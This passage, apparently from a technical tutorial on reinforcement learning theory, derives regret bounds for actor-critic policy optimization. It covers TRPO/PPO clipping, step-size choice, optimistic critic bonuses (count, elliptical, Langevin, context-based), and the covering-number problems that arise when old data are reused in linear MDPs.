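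*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (TRPO, 2015) limits the KL divergence from the old policy to the new one, KL(π ‖ p) instead of KL(p ‖ π), averaged over the states in the data. In the example at x, using this reversed divergence as the penalty would raise the probability of a to 0.71 instead of 0.73, and the difference shrinks with the step size. TRPO also replaces the objective with a linear approximation and the constraint with a quadratic one, then searches along the resulting direction for a step that improves the original objective and satisfies the original constraint. If it finds none, it keeps the old policy, as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains. Without this search, the method occasionally took steps large enough to ruin the policy.

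PPO was meant to be simpler, but a fixed KL penalty with ordinary stochastic gradient steps did not work well enough in the experiments behind *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). The usual version instead clips the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, so a sample stops contributing to the gradient once its ratio passes a set limit in the direction the advantage favours. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) treats this clipping as a stabiliser that also distorts the gradient, and notes that many implementations stop reusing a batch once the measured KL divergence passes a threshold. Colletti and Holzinger (2026), in *KLip-PPO*, show that the clipped gradient exactly equals that of a KL penalty whose strength varies from sample to sample and jumps at the clipping limit, so there is no single η to use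 in a proof.

PPO and TRPO usually train a neural network, so a change made for one state also alters the action probabilities in others. The regret bound below assumes the exact update in every state, so it doesn't cover either method as people run it. *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* (2026) calls the connection between PPO and TRPO too heuristic to support theorems and proves convergence by treating PPO as approximate gradient ascent.

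### The one-step inequality

Let p⋆ be the comparator's action probabilities in the chosen state. If the critic's values lie between 0 and H, then

⟨Q̂, p⋆ − π⟩ ≤ [KL(p⋆ ‖ π) − KL(p⋆ ‖ π′)]/η + ηH²/2.

The left side is the learner's loss relative to the comparator in this episode, measured with the critic's values. If this loss exceeds ηH²/2, the update must move the policy closer to the comparator.

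The proof uses the identity from the derivation twice. At p = p⋆ it gives

η⟨Q̂, p⋆⟩ = KL(p⋆ ‖ π) − KL(p⋆ ‖ π′) + log Z,

and at p = π′ it gives log Z = η⟨Q̂, π′⟩ − KL(π′ ‖ π). Combining them and subtracting η⟨Q̂, π⟩,

η⟨Q̂, p⋆ − π⟩ = KL(p⋆ ‖ π) − KL(p⋆ ‖ π′) + η⟨Q̂, π′ − π⟩ − KL(π′ ‖ π).

It remains to bound the last two terms. Let x = Σ_a |π′(a) − π(a)|. The first term is at most ηHx, since no value exceeds H. The second is −KL(π′ ‖ π), which is at most −x²/2 by Pinsker's inequality. The sum of the two terms is therefore at most ηHx − x²/2, which is largest at x = ηH, where it equals η²H²/2. Dividing by η completes the proof.

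At x in the two-step example, the remaining reward is at most 1, so 1 can replace H. With η = 0.1, the update raises the probability of a from 0.5 to 0.525. The divergence from the comparator, which always plays a, falls from 0.693 to 0.644. Dividing the unrounded fall by η gives 0.4875, and adding the allowance of 0.05 gives a bound of 0.5375. The true loss is 0.50.

### Adding up the episodes

Summing the inequality over k makes the divergences telescope. Only the first and last remain, and the last enters with a minus sign, so it can be dropped. The first is at most log A, because the initial policy is uniform. In every state and at every step,

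Σ_k ⟨Q̂_h^k(s, ·), π⋆_h(· | s) − π_h^k(· | s)⟩ ≤ (log A)/η + ηH²K/2.

The right side does not depend on s, so averaging over the comparator's states leaves it unchanged. Adding the H steps bounds the actor term by

(H log A)/η + ηH³K/2.

The sum is smallest when its two parts are equal, at η = √(2 log A/(KH²)), where it equals H²√(2K log A). Lin and colleagues obtain this bound with the same constant.

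The inequality is a deterministic, algebraic statement about each update. It doesn't require Q̂ to estimate anything, so it holds even if an adversary picks Q̂^k after seeing π^k. Lin and colleagues rely on this when they apply the inequality to critics fitted to the learner's own data. The inequality also covers adversarial rewards. It holds for every p⋆ at once, so the comparator may be the best policy in hindsight, chosen after the last episode.

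As in the exact case, the comparator and the transitions must stay fixed. A changing comparator would also stop the divergences from cancelling. Clipping matters too, because the bound would double if the critic's values could reach 2H, even with the best η for that range. Estimators with large variance, which arise when the learner sees only the rewards it receives, need a different version of the inequality.

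### Choosing the step size

With H = 10, A = 4 and K = 10,000, the best step size is η ≈ 0.0017 and the bound is about 16,650, or 1.7 per episode out of a possible 10. A step size ten times too large or too small makes one part of the bound ten times larger and the other ten times smaller. The total is then about 84,100, or 8.4 per episode, which is close to no guarantee. A step size wrong by a factor of two raises the bound by only 25 per cent.

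The two errors have different effects, although the bound treats them alike. If one of the four actions in a state is always worth 1 more than the other three, Hedge loses about (log 4)/η before it settles on that action, so larger steps are better. Now suppose the four actions are routes chosen at the first step. Two of them earn 10 in odd-numbered episodes and 0 in even ones, and the other two do the reverse, so every fixed route averages 5. Hedge gives the first pair more probability after each odd episode, just before that pair earns nothing, and loses about ηH²K/8 in total.

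| Step size | Bound on the actor term | Loss with steady values | Loss with alternating values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00017 | 84,100 | 5,626 | 21 |
| 0.0017 | 16,650 | 833 | 208 |
| 0.017 | 84,100 | 84 | 2,077 |
| Greedy on the latest values | none | under 1 | about 50,000 |

The losses are for a single state and step, so a tenth of the bound applies to them. A learner that stayed uniform would lose 7,500 in the steady case, so the learner with the smallest step size has improved little in 10,000 episodes.

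Subtracting H/2 from every value improves the constant and leaves the update unchanged. It halves the largest absolute value, which reduces the allowance from ηH²/2 to ηH²/8. Doubling η to match lowers the bound to 8,330. The values at step h also never exceed H − h + 1, so later steps can use larger step sizes, in inverse proportion to that range. Together, the two changes lower the bound to about 4,580, or 0.46 per episode.

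The formula for η requires knowing K in advance. If K is unknown, the learner can divide the episodes into blocks of length 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and reset the actor to uniform with a new η at the start of each block. Summing the bounds for the blocks gives a total at most 3.4 times the bound for known K. The critic can keep its data from one block to the next.

### When a greedy update is better

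As η grows, the update approaches the greedy one, which puts all the probability on the action with the highest current value. With exact values and fixed rewards, the greedy update is policy iteration. The first update makes the last step optimal, since nothing later affects it. The second update then uses correct values for the step before, and so on back to the start. Cai and colleagues note that policy iteration reaches the best policy within H episodes, so its total regret is at most H², or 100 in the example.

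The bound of 16,650 hides this speed because it charges the full allowance in every episode. A sharper argument is available when values are exact and rewards are fixed. The last two terms in the proof of the one-step inequality, divided by η, are at most ⟨Q, π′ − π⟩, the immediate gain from the update. By the performance difference lemma, this is no more than the rise in the state's value between episodes, because every update improves the policy in every state. The value at step h can rise by at most H − h + 1 over the whole run, so

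Reg(K) ≤ (H log A)/η + H(H + 1)/2,

however large K is. In the example, η = 1/H gives 194, and letting η grow without limit gives 55. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* uses this argument in the discounted setting to show that the gap after T updates shrinks as 1/T. An earlier analysis had given 1/√T with decreasing step sizes, according to *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Increasing the step size fast enough makes the gap shrink geometrically, as *An Approximate Policy Iteration Viewpoint of Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2022) proves.

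Small steps can be slow in this setting. Barua and Khodadadian (2026), in *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient*, construct problems on which exact updates with η = 1/H need at least H² log A/(128ε) iterations to come within ε of the best policy.

The advantage of large steps shrinks once the learner has to estimate the values. Large steps amplify sampling errors along with real differences, so one of Barua and Khodadadian's methods doubles the number of samples each time it doubles η. Cai and colleagues point out that no method can beat √K regret in the worst case when the transitions are unknown, even with fixed rewards. The cautious update already achieves that rate, so a greedy one could improve only the other factors in the regret bound.

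The greedy update has no protection against changing rewards. In the alternating example, it always picks a route that earned 10 in the previous episode and earns nothing in the current one, so it loses about 5 per episode throughout the run. The exponentiated-gradient update's current probabilities reflect earlier episodes as well, so it would lose only half as much even with an enormous η.

### Very many or continuous actions

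The bound grows with √(log A), which is usually mild. Increasing the number of actions from four to a million raises it from 16,650 to about 52,600. But if an action is a whole reply of 100 words from a vocabulary of 50,000, log A is about 1,082, and keeping the bound's average at 1.7 per episode would take 780 times as many episodes as with four actions.

The dH²√K regret bound of Cai and colleagues does not include the number of actions, A, because their theorem assumes that log A is at most of order d², up to logarithmic factors. Under this assumption, the critic's part of the bound dominates the actor's. They describe the result as allowing infinitely many actions, but the assumption rules that out.

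A good starting policy tightens the bound, because log A entered the proof only as the largest possible value of KL(π⋆ ‖ π¹). *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) keeps this divergence in its bound instead of replacing it with log A. If the initial policy assigns probability p_0 to the comparator's action, the divergence is log(1/p_0). For a language model that produces the best reply one time in a thousand, the divergence is 6.9, compared with 1,082 for log A. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) likewise states its convergence result in terms of the base model's probability of an optimal response.

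With continuous actions, a comparator that always takes one exact action has infinite divergence from any starting density, which makes the bound infinite. The comparator must instead spread its choice over a small range of actions. If actions range over [0, 1] and the comparator chooses uniformly from an interval of width 0.001, its divergence from the uniform policy is again 6.9. For a robot with twenty such controls, the divergence is 138, which puts the bound at about 166,000 in the running example, more than the 100,000 that the learner could lose. The same difficulty arises in *Mirror descent actor-critic methods for entropy regularised MDPs in general spaces* (2026), where the proof that the critic stays bounded requires every policy to keep a bounded KL divergence from a fixed reference distribution.

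## Building an optimistic critic with bonuses

After the actor's term is bounded, the remaining regret comes from the critic's Bellman error under the comparator policy and under the learner's policy, and the bonus has to control both.

### One update, with and without bonuses

Take a problem with one state, one step and two actions, or arms. The learner has pulled arm A 100 times for an average reward of 0.6, and arm B four times for an average of 0.5. Its policy is uniform, the step size is η = 0.5, and the bonus after n pulls is 1/√n. The bonuses are 0.1 and 0.5, so the critic's values are 0.7 for A and 1.0 for B, and the update gives B the probability

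exp(0.5 × 1.0) / [exp(0.5 × 0.7) + exp(0.5 × 1.0)] = 0.537.

Without bonuses the values are 0.6 and 0.5, and B's probability falls to 0.488.

Four pulls are weak evidence against B. If each pull gives a reward of 0 or 1 and B's true mean is 0.8, the first four pulls average 0.5 or less in 18 per cent of runs. With the bonus, the learner collects more evidence before it moves away from B. If B keeps averaging 0.5, its bonus falls to 0.2 after 25 pulls. If A still has 100 pulls, the two arms then tie at 0.7, and later updates favour A.

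A value-based method with the same bonuses would pull B with certainty, because it always takes the action with the highest optimistic value. The exponentiated-gradient update shifts only 3.7 percentage points of probability towards B.

### Count bonuses in a table

With more than one step, the bonus must also cover uncertainty about where an action leads. Efroni, Shani and colleagues (2020), in *Optimistic Policy Optimization with Bandit Feedback*, give the simplest version, for tabular problems with fixed reward distributions and bandit feedback. They minimise costs, so they subtract the bonuses, which is equivalent to adding them to rewards.

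For each state, action and step, the learner keeps the number of earlier visits n, the average observed reward r̄ and the observed frequencies P̄ of the next states. It then computes the critic backwards from the last step:

Q̂_h^k(s, a) = min{ r̄_h(s, a) + Σ_{s′} P̄_h(s′ | s, a) V̂_{h+1}^k(s′) + b_h^k(s, a), H − h + 1 },

where V̂ averages Q̂ over the current policy's actions, as before. Apart from a slight rounding up of one logarithm, the bonus is

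b_h^k(s, a) = √(2L/n) + H√(4SL/n), with L = log(9SAH²K/δ),

and n = 1 for combinations the learner has never tried. Here δ is the probability that the guarantee fails.

The first part of the bonus covers the error in the average reward, by Hoeffding's inequality. The second part covers the error in the transitions. With high probability, the absolute differences between P̄ and P add up to at most √(4SL/n), and no next value exceeds H, so the error in the expected next value is at most H times that sum. The factor √S appears because V̂ depends on the same data as P̄, so the argument has to cover every possible value function at once. A bound for one fixed value function would not need this factor.

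These bonuses are large. For the twenty-press lock with K = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, L is about 23.4, and the transition part of the bonus alone exceeds H = 20 for the first 187 visits to a combination.

An older alternative to the additive bonus is to search, in every state, for the most favourable transition probabilities consistent with the data. Efroni and colleagues' analysis gives the same regret bound for that approach, but the additive bonus takes less computation.

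### The two-sided condition

With probability at least 1 − δ, this critic satisfies

−2b_h^k(s, a) ≤ ξ_h^k(s, a) ≤ 0

for every state, action, step and episode, where ξ is the Bellman error. Before clipping,

ξ = (r − r̄) + Σ_{s′} (P − P̄)(s′ | s, a) V̂(s′) − b.

The sum of the first two terms lies between −b and b because each part of the bonus bounds the magnitude of one term. Subtracting b from this sum gives the condition. Clipping preserves the condition because the Bellman target r + E[V̂] is at most H − h + 1, so lowering Q̂ to that cap brings it closer to the target without taking it below.

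Now put the condition into the regret decomposition. The comparator's Bellman error is at most zero, so it drops out. The learner's enters with a minus sign and is at most twice the bonus, so

Reg(K) ≤ actor term + 2 Σ_k Σ_h E_{π^k}[b_h^k(s_h, a_h)].

The comparator's states now appear only in the actor term, and the remaining sum runs over states that the learner itself visits.

Efroni and colleagues point out that this kind of optimism is weaker than it may sound. Using the lemma from the section on splitting the regret, with the learner's own policy on both sides, gives

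V̂_1^k(s_1) − V_1^{π^k}(s_1) = −Σ_h E_{π^k}[ξ_h^k(s_h, a_h)] ≥ 0,

so the critic overestimates the current policy. It may still fall far short of the best policy's value, which the estimates of optimistic value-based methods never do. In the x/y problem, the exact critic for the uniform learner satisfies the condition, yet it values the start at 0.45 when the best policy earns 1.

### OPPO's critic, line by line

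Cai and colleagues call their algorithm OPPO, for optimistic PPO. It works in linear mixture MDPs, where P_h(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a, s′) · θ_h. It assumes full information about the rewards, so it needs a bonus only for the transitions.

After playing episode k and seeing the reward function r^k, OPPO sets V̂_{H+1}^k = 0 and repeats the following lines for h = H, H − 1, …, 1:

1. Λ_h^k = I + Σ_{i<k} x_h^i (x_h^i)ᵀ
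2. w_h^k = (Λ_h^k)⁻¹ Σ_{i<k} x_h^i V̂_{h+1}^i(s_{h+1}^i)
3. x_h^k(s, a) = Σ_{s′} φ(s, a, s′) V̂_{h+1}^k(s′)
4. b_h^k(s, a) = β √( x_h^k(s, a)ᵀ (Λ_h^k)⁻¹ x_h^k(s, a) )
5. Q̂_h^k(s, a) = r_h^k(s, a) + x_h^k(s, a) · w_h^k + b_h^k(s, a), clipped to between 0 and H − h + 1
6. V̂_h^k(s) = Σ_a π_h^k(a | s) Q̂_h^k(s, a)

In the first two lines, x_h^i is short for x_h^i(s_h^i, a_h^i), the vector for the state and action that occurred in episode i.

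Line 3 is the easiest place to start. In the example with d simulators, the vector x lists the expected next value under each simulator. If these are 4 and 9 for two simulators and the true weights are 0.7 and 0.3, the true expected next value is 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 9 = 5.5. In general it equals x · θ_h, so it can be estimated by linear regression, with the d entries of θ_h as the unknowns.

Lines 1 and 2 perform ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. Each past episode i supplies one data point, which pairs the vector x_h^i with the value V̂_{h+1}^i of the state that came next. V̂_{h+1}^i is the value function from episode i, not the current one. This is valid because θ_h relates any value function to its own vector x.

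The bonus in line 4 is smaller when past data cover the direction of x better. For example, if d = 2 and the past vectors are 99 copies of (1, 0), then Λ is diagonal with entries 100 and 1. A new pair with x = (1, 0) has bonus 0.1β, one with x = (0, 1) has bonus β, and one with x = (0.6, 0.8) has bonus 0.80β. So a pair that the learner has never tried can have a small bonus if its vector resembles those in the data. The bonus is called elliptical because, in two dimensions, the vectors with the same bonus form an ellipse.

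In the tabular case, once the value function has settled, the elliptical bonus is close to β/√n, like a count bonus. At the last step nothing is uncertain, because the reward is known and every next value is zero. Both x and the bonus are therefore zero, and the critic equals the reward.

Line 5 needs a β large enough to cover the regression error. Write ε_i for the difference between the next value observed in episode i and its expectation. Substituting the data into line 2 gives, with x short for x_h^k(s, a) and Λ for Λ_h^k,

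x · w_h^k − x · θ_h = xᵀ Λ⁻¹ Σ_{i<k} x_h^i ε_i − xᵀ Λ⁻¹ θ_h.

The first term is noise and the second is the bias from the ridge penalty. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, each is at most √(xᵀΛ⁻¹x) times a factor that does not depend on the pair (s, a). This factor is at most √d for the bias, since the model assumes that ‖θ_h‖ ≤ √d. For the noise, it is of order H√d up to logarithms, by a concentration inequality for sums whose terms depend on the past. So setting β = C·H√(d log(dHK/δ)), for a constant C, makes the regression error at most b everywhere, and the two-sided condition follows as in the tabular case.

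The noise bound requires each ε_i to have mean zero given the past. OPPO ensures this by leaving episode k out of the sums in lines 1 and 2, so V̂^k is complete before the transitions of episode k can influence it. This step of the proof no longer holds if an implementation adds the newest episode before evaluating the policy. The argument also fails in a linear MDP, where the critic must use its current value function as the target for old transitions. The next section covers that case.

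### Adding up the bonuses

In the linear case, the sum of bonuses along the learner's path comes from the elliptical potential lemma. For vectors x_1, …, x_K and Λ_k = I + Σ_{i<k} x_i x_iᵀ, the lemma states that

Σ_{k=1}^{K} min{1, x_kᵀ Λ_k⁻¹ x_k} ≤ 2 log det Λ_{K+1}.

To see why, write u_k = x_kᵀ Λ_k⁻¹ x_k. Adding x_k x_kᵀ to Λ_k multiplies its determinant by 1 + u_k, so the sum of log(1 + u_k) telescopes. The bound then follows from min{1, u} ≤ 2 log(1 + u), which holds for every u ≥ 0. In one dimension with x_k = 1 for every k, u_k is 1/k, and for K = 10,000 the left side is 9.8 and the right side is 18.4.

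In OPPO no vector is longer than H√d, so det Λ_{K+1} is at most (1 + dH²K)^d and the right side is at most 2d log(1 + dH²K). Each visit to a poorly covered direction multiplies the determinant by a large factor, so there can be only about d log K such visits in K episodes, however the learner behaves.

The lemma bounds squares, and the bonuses are square roots. A second use of Cauchy-Schwarz gives

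Σ_k min{1, √u_k} ≤ √(K Σ_k min{1, u_k}) ≤ √(2dK log(1 + dH²K)).

Multiplying by β, which is of order H√d, and summing over the H steps gives dH²√K up to logarithms. The actor's term and the random fluctuations, both bounded earlier, are no larger under the limit that Cai and colleagues place on log A, so the total matches the dH²√K bound in their theorem.

In the tabular case, the same calculation uses visit counts. At each step, the sum of 1/√n over K visits is largest when the visits are spread evenly over the SA combinations, when it is about 2√(SAK). With a bonus of order H√(S/n) and H steps, the regret is of order S√A·H²√K. Efroni and colleagues quote a lower bound of order √(SAH³K) for any algorithm, so their result is within a factor of √(SH) of the best possible, again up to logarithms.

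A tabular MDP written as a linear mixture has d = S²A, so OPPO's bound becomes S²A·H²√K, which is S√A times the count-based bound. Efroni and colleagues' comparison table instead lists √(S³A³H⁴K) for OPPO, which matches an earlier version of OPPO's analysis with d = SA. Cai and colleagues later corrected an error in that version by switching to the present linear model.

The constants matter too. For a table the size of the twenty-press lock (d = 8, H = 20, δ = 0.01), the critic's part of OPPO's bound falls below HK, the largest possible regret for that horizon, only after about 37 million episodes. For the count bonus, the figure is about 6 million.

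### Optimism from noise

Keeping and inverting Λ is practical for a linear critic but not for a large neural network. Instead of using a bonus formula, Lin and colleagues get optimism in linear MDPs by training the critic with Langevin Monte Carlo, which adds a small Gaussian noise vector to every gradient descent step on the ridge regression loss.

The noise has roughly the same effect as an elliptical bonus. The loss is steep in directions with plenty of data, so gradient steps quickly undo each random push, but it is flat in directions with little data, so the weights drift farther. In the two-dimensional example with Λ entries of 100 and 1, the weights spread about ten times as far in the second direction as in the first, matching the ratio between the bonuses.

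A single noisy critic is as likely to be too low as too high. Lin and colleagues therefore train M critics, take the largest value for each state and action, and clip it. If each critic were high enough with probability 0.16, 30 independent critics would all be too low only 0.5 per cent of the time. For the largest value to be high enough at every state-action pair at once, M has to grow in proportion to d.

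The resulting Bellman error is again at most zero, and at least −Γ times the square root in the elliptical bonus. With fresh data for each policy, Γ is of order Hd^(3/2), whereas a bonus formula would achieve Hd. The extra factor of √d comes from avoiding confidence sets. Lin and colleagues also ran a neural-network version on Atari games, where it performed about as well as PPO and the value-based method DQN.

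### Bonuses from past action probabilities

Counts are useless when the same state hardly ever comes up twice. This is the normal case in contextual bandits, where each episode has a single step and the state, usually called the context, might describe a visitor to a website. Levy and Mansour (2026), in *Optimal Regret for Policy Optimization in Contextual Bandits*, replace the count with the number of times the learner would have chosen the action on average if the current context had appeared in every earlier episode:

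N_k(s, a) = Σ_{i<k} π^i(a | s),  b_k(s, a) = min{1, κ/(1 + N_k(s, a))}.

The critic is the sum of this bonus and a prediction f̂(s, a), fitted by least-squares regression over a finite function class F that contains the true mean reward r. The scale κ is of order √(K log|F|/A).

This bonus shrinks as 1/N instead of 1/√N and does not cover the prediction error at every pair. The proof splits the error in two:

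|f̂ − r| ≤ κ/(1 + N) + (1 + N)(f̂ − r)²/(4κ).

The bonus cancels the first part, so the comparator's Bellman error is at most the second part, which can be positive. But N(f̂ − r)² is the squared error weighted by the past policies' probabilities of choosing that action, and regression keeps this small on average over contexts because those policies collected the data. The comparator's term therefore adds up to order √(AK log|F|) instead of dropping out, and the regret has the same order, which is the best possible up to logarithms.

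To evaluate the bonus at a new context, the learner has to reconstruct every past policy there, which makes the running time quadratic in the number of episodes K. With 10,000 episodes, that means about 50 million policy updates. In Levy and Mansour's tests on 18 small datasets, the method was competitive with established contextual bandit algorithms, but none of them was consistently best.

*Near-Optimal Regret for Policy Optimization in Contextual MDPs* (Levy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to episodes with H steps, where the context determines both rewards and transitions. The natural replacement for the sum of action probabilities is the sum of past policies' occupancies, but these depend on transition probabilities that the learner doesn't know. Earlier methods handled this by assuming that every state is easy to reach or by restricting the function classes. Levy and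 colleagues make neither assumption and prove a regret bound of order H⁴√(SAK log(|F||P|)), where |F| and |P| are the numbers of candidate reward and transition functions. This matches the known lower bound except in its dependence on H.

| Source of optimism | Proved for | What the learner computes | Where optimism holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts (Efroni and colleagues) | Tables | A visit count for each state, action and step | Everywhere, with high probability |
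| Elliptical bonus (Cai and colleagues) | Linear mixture MDPs | A d × d matrix for each step | Everywhere, with high probability |
| Langevin noise (Lin and colleagues) | Linear MDPs | About d noisy critics for each step | Everywhere, with high probability |
| Past action probabilities (Levy and Mansour) | Contextual bandits | Every past policy, again for each new context | On average over contexts, up to a small error |

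Later sections describe threshold bonuses, which switch off once the data cover a state well enough, and dilated bonuses, which help with adversarial losses.

### When the learner can do without a bonus

In contextual bandits, small update steps can replace the bonus. Attias, Levy and colleagues show this in *Vanilla Policy Optimization Is Both Optimal and Differentially Private* (2026). They run the exponentiated-gradient update on plain regression predictions, starting from a uniform policy, and prove regret of order √(AK log|F|) up to logarithmic factors, the same rate as with Levy and Mansour's bonus.

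A small step size η keeps every action in use for a while. Suppose an action is worse than the best one by a gap Δ. If the predictions are accurate, each update shrinks its probability relative to the best action's by a factor of only exp(−ηΔ), so both actions keep probabilities of order 1/A for about 1/(ηΔ) episodes. With four actions, 10,000 episodes and a bound of 12 on the total regression error, the theorem's step size is about 0.005. An action with a gap of 0.1 then stays in regular use for about 2,100 episodes, which provides enough data to reveal most errors in the predictions.

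Attias and colleagues prove that after about log(AK)/(ηΔ) episodes, either the inferior action has probability below 1/(AK), which is too small to matter, or its gap is at most of order Aη times the accumulated squared prediction error. An inferior action can therefore keep a non-negligible probability only in contexts where the predictions have been wrong for a long time, and the regression guarantee makes such contexts rare.

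In the two-armed example, the update without a bonus lowered the probability of pulling B from 0.5 to 0.488. The learner would still pull B almost half the time, so it would soon correct an unlucky start, whereas a greedy update would have dropped B altogether.

The result depends on each episode having only one step. A uniform policy then tries each of the A actions once every A episodes on average, whatever the context, and no action affects which contexts appear later. On the twenty-press lock, small policy updates would only keep the policy uniform, and a uniform policy almost never finds the reward.

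Explicit exploration can still help in the one-step case. Attias and colleagues also tested versions with differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can influence the learned policy, usually by adding randomness. Ordinary updates were generally competitive, but extra exploration could improve the results when privacy requirements were strong.

### Bonuses of the wrong size

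A bonus that is too small and one that is too large can both produce a flat reward curve, but for opposite reasons.

If the bonus is too small, the critic can undervalue an action that the learner has rarely tried. With a bonus of 0.1/√n in the two-armed example, the values are 0.61 and 0.55, and B's probability falls to 0.493, nearly as low as with no bonus. In a longer problem, the policy may then become nearly deterministic early on, like the learner that always played R in the x/y problem, and training appears to have converged. One sign of this is that runs with different random seeds settle at different rewards, because the outcome depends on the first few samples. Another is that the critic's value at the start state falls below the policy's actual average reward. By the identity above, optimism has then failed even on the learner's own path. A critic that passes this check may still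 be too low on the comparator's path.

If the bonus is too large, most of the critic's values equal the cap. Equal values cancel in the exponentiated-gradient update, so the policy stays close to uniform and every seed gives the same poor reward. The critic's value at the start state stays near H, far above the policy's actual return.

The constants from the proofs often have this effect. In the two-armed problem with K = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, the reward part of Efroni and colleagues' bonus is 5.8/√n. Both arms start at the cap of 1, so the update leaves the policy at one half each. Arm A stays at the cap until it has been pulled 209 times. With Levy and Mansour's constants, κ is about 930 for four actions, 10,000 episodes and a class of 1,000 functions, and the policy stays exactly uniform for the first 3,700 episodes.

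Theorists err on the side of a large β because a β that is too small removes the guarantee, whereas doubling β at most doubles the critic's part of the regret bound. In their experiments, Levy and Mansour replaced the theoretical scale with one proportional to √(k/A) in episode k and tuned the constant separately for each dataset.

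## Using fresh data or reusing old data

In a linear mixture MDP, one unknown vector θ_h serves every value function, so the critic's regression can pair each old transition with the value function of its own episode. In a linear MDP, the expected next value under a function V is φ(s, a) · w with w = Σ_{s′} μ_h(s′) V(s′), so every value function has its own w. To evaluate the current policy, the learner has to apply the current value function to all the next states on record:

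w_h^k = (Λ_h^k)⁻¹ Σ_{i<k} φ(s_h^i, a_h^i) V̂_{h+1}^k(s_{h+1}^i), with Λ_h^k = I + Σ_{i<k} φ(s_h^i, a_h^i) φ(s_h^i, a_h^i)ᵀ.

But V̂_{h+1}^k depends on those same next states, through both the critic and the policy, so the noise in this regression no longer has mean zero given the past.

### How reused data inflate the bonus

Suppose an action leads to one of 10,000 equally likely states, and the learner has taken it 100 times. In each of the 10,000 states, one button is worth 1 and the other 0. A policy could press the right button in the 100 or so states that appear in the data and the wrong button everywhere else. Its average next value would be 1 in the data, but its true expected next value would be about 0.01. A policy fixed before the data was collected would almost never show such a gap, but the actor forms its policy after seeing the data.

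The usual cure is to prove that the regression is accurate for every value function the learner could end up with. If there are N of them and each estimate fails with probability at most δ/N, then the chance that any fails is at most δ. For an infinite class, N is the covering number, the number of functions needed to approximate every member to a given accuracy. In the bound used by Zhong and Zhang (2023), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Optimistic Proximal Policy Optimization*, the multiplier in front of the elliptical bonus is then, up to smaller terms,

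β ≈ 2H √((d/2) log K + log(N/δ)).

The covering number N is manageable for a value-based method because the policy is greedy. The value estimate is V̂(s) = max_a Q̂(s, a), and taking a maximum never moves two functions further apart, so covering the critics is enough. A critic consists of d regression weights and a d × d matrix for the bonus, so log N is of order d² and β is of order dH.

The exponentiated-gradient policy is much harder to cover, because its exponent is η times the sum of all the critics so far. Zhong and Zhang cover it by covering each critic in the sum. If the exponents of two such policies differ by at most x everywhere, the ratio of their action probabilities is at most exp(2x), with one factor of exp(x) from the numerator and one from the normalisation. Their KL divergence is then at most 2x, so by Pinsker's inequality the absolute differences between their probabilities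 sum to at most 2√x. Approximating each critic closely therefore approximates the policy closely. But the critics' approximations can occur in any combination, so the number of policies in the cover is the product of the numbers of approximations for each critic, and log N is of order Ud² after U critic updates.

The multiplier β is now of order dH√U, and the bonuses sum to d^(3/2) H² √(UK). If the learner updates its critic in every episode, U = K and the bound grows linearly in K, which makes it vacuous. With d = 4, H = 10 and constants ignored, a greedy method has β = 40, and its bonus in a given direction falls below the cap of 10 after 16 visits. After 10,000 critic updates, β is 4,000 and the bonus takes 160,000 visits to fall below the cap.

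The policy class grows only when the actor uses a new critic. Tan, Fan and Wei (2025), in *Actor-Critics Can Achieve Optimal Sample Efficiency*, point out that if the actor takes 100 steps with one critic, the exponent contains 100η times a single function, which is no harder to cover than the function itself. They also find that the policy class does not grow at all if the average of any number of clipped critics is also in the critic class, which is true of tabular critics but not linear ones.

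### Why a sum of linear critics takes so much space

Without clipping or bonuses, a sum of linear critics is also linear and needs only d weights, since Σ_i φ · w^i = φ · (Σ_i w^i). With clipping, the sum can become more complex with each added critic. In one dimension, min{x, 1} has a kink at x = 1 and min{2x, 1} has one at x = 1/2, so their sum has two kinks. A sum of a thousand clipped critics can have a thousand kinks, too many to describe with a short list of numbers. Bonuses add a similar difficulty if each critic uses a different matrix Λ.

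Cassel and Rosenberg (2024) explain in *Warm-up Free Policy Optimization* why a linear critic cannot simply drop clipping. In the tabular setting, the estimated next-state probabilities are observed frequencies, so they are nonnegative and sum to one. In a linear MDP, least squares can give estimates that are negative, or whose absolute values sum to more than one. If that sum were 1.5, an error could grow by half at every step, or by a factor of about 3,300 over twenty steps. Clipping stops this growth by keeping every value estimate within the range of possible returns.

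A proof can avoid the covering problem by using fresh data, making fewer updates, keeping the sum of critics compact, taking the policy out of the regression target, or replacing the sum with a policy that has a fixed number of parameters.

### Discarding old data

The most direct solution is to collect a new batch after fixing the policy. In *Optimistic Natural Policy Gradient*, Liu, Weisz and colleagues (2023) play the current policy for B episodes, fit an optimistic critic to those episodes alone, update the actor and discard the batch. The policy is built from earlier critics but does not depend on the new batch, so the analysis does not need to cover the policy class.

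Let L measure the difficulty of fitting the critic, defined so that its estimate at the start state exceeds the policy's true value by at most √(L/B), up to logarithms. Getting this excess below ε takes B = L/ε² episodes per batch. The actor needs of order H⁴ log A/ε² updates, as in the bound on its term, so the total is of order

LH⁴/ε⁴ episodes.

In a linear MDP this is d²/ε⁴, ignoring factors of H. Liu and colleagues describe it as the first polynomial guarantee for a purely on-policy method that has to explore. "On-policy" means that each update uses only data from the current policy.

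Using each batch for several updates reduces the total. One update changes any action's probability by a factor of at most exp(ηH), because the critic's values lie between 0 and H. An episode contains H actions, so its probability changes by a factor of at most exp(ηH²). After 1/(ηH²) updates, the factor is still at most e, and the batch remains a reasonable sample of the current policy's behaviour. With a step size of order ε/H³, each batch can be used for about H/ε updates, which lowers the total to LH³/ε³, or d²/ε³ in a linear MDP. For H = 10, A = 4 and ε = 0.5, ignoring constants, the actor makes about 55,000 updates from 2,800 batches. The theorem guarantees an ε-optimal policy only with probability 1/2, so a user who wants more certainty has to repeat the run and compare the results, as in the first section.

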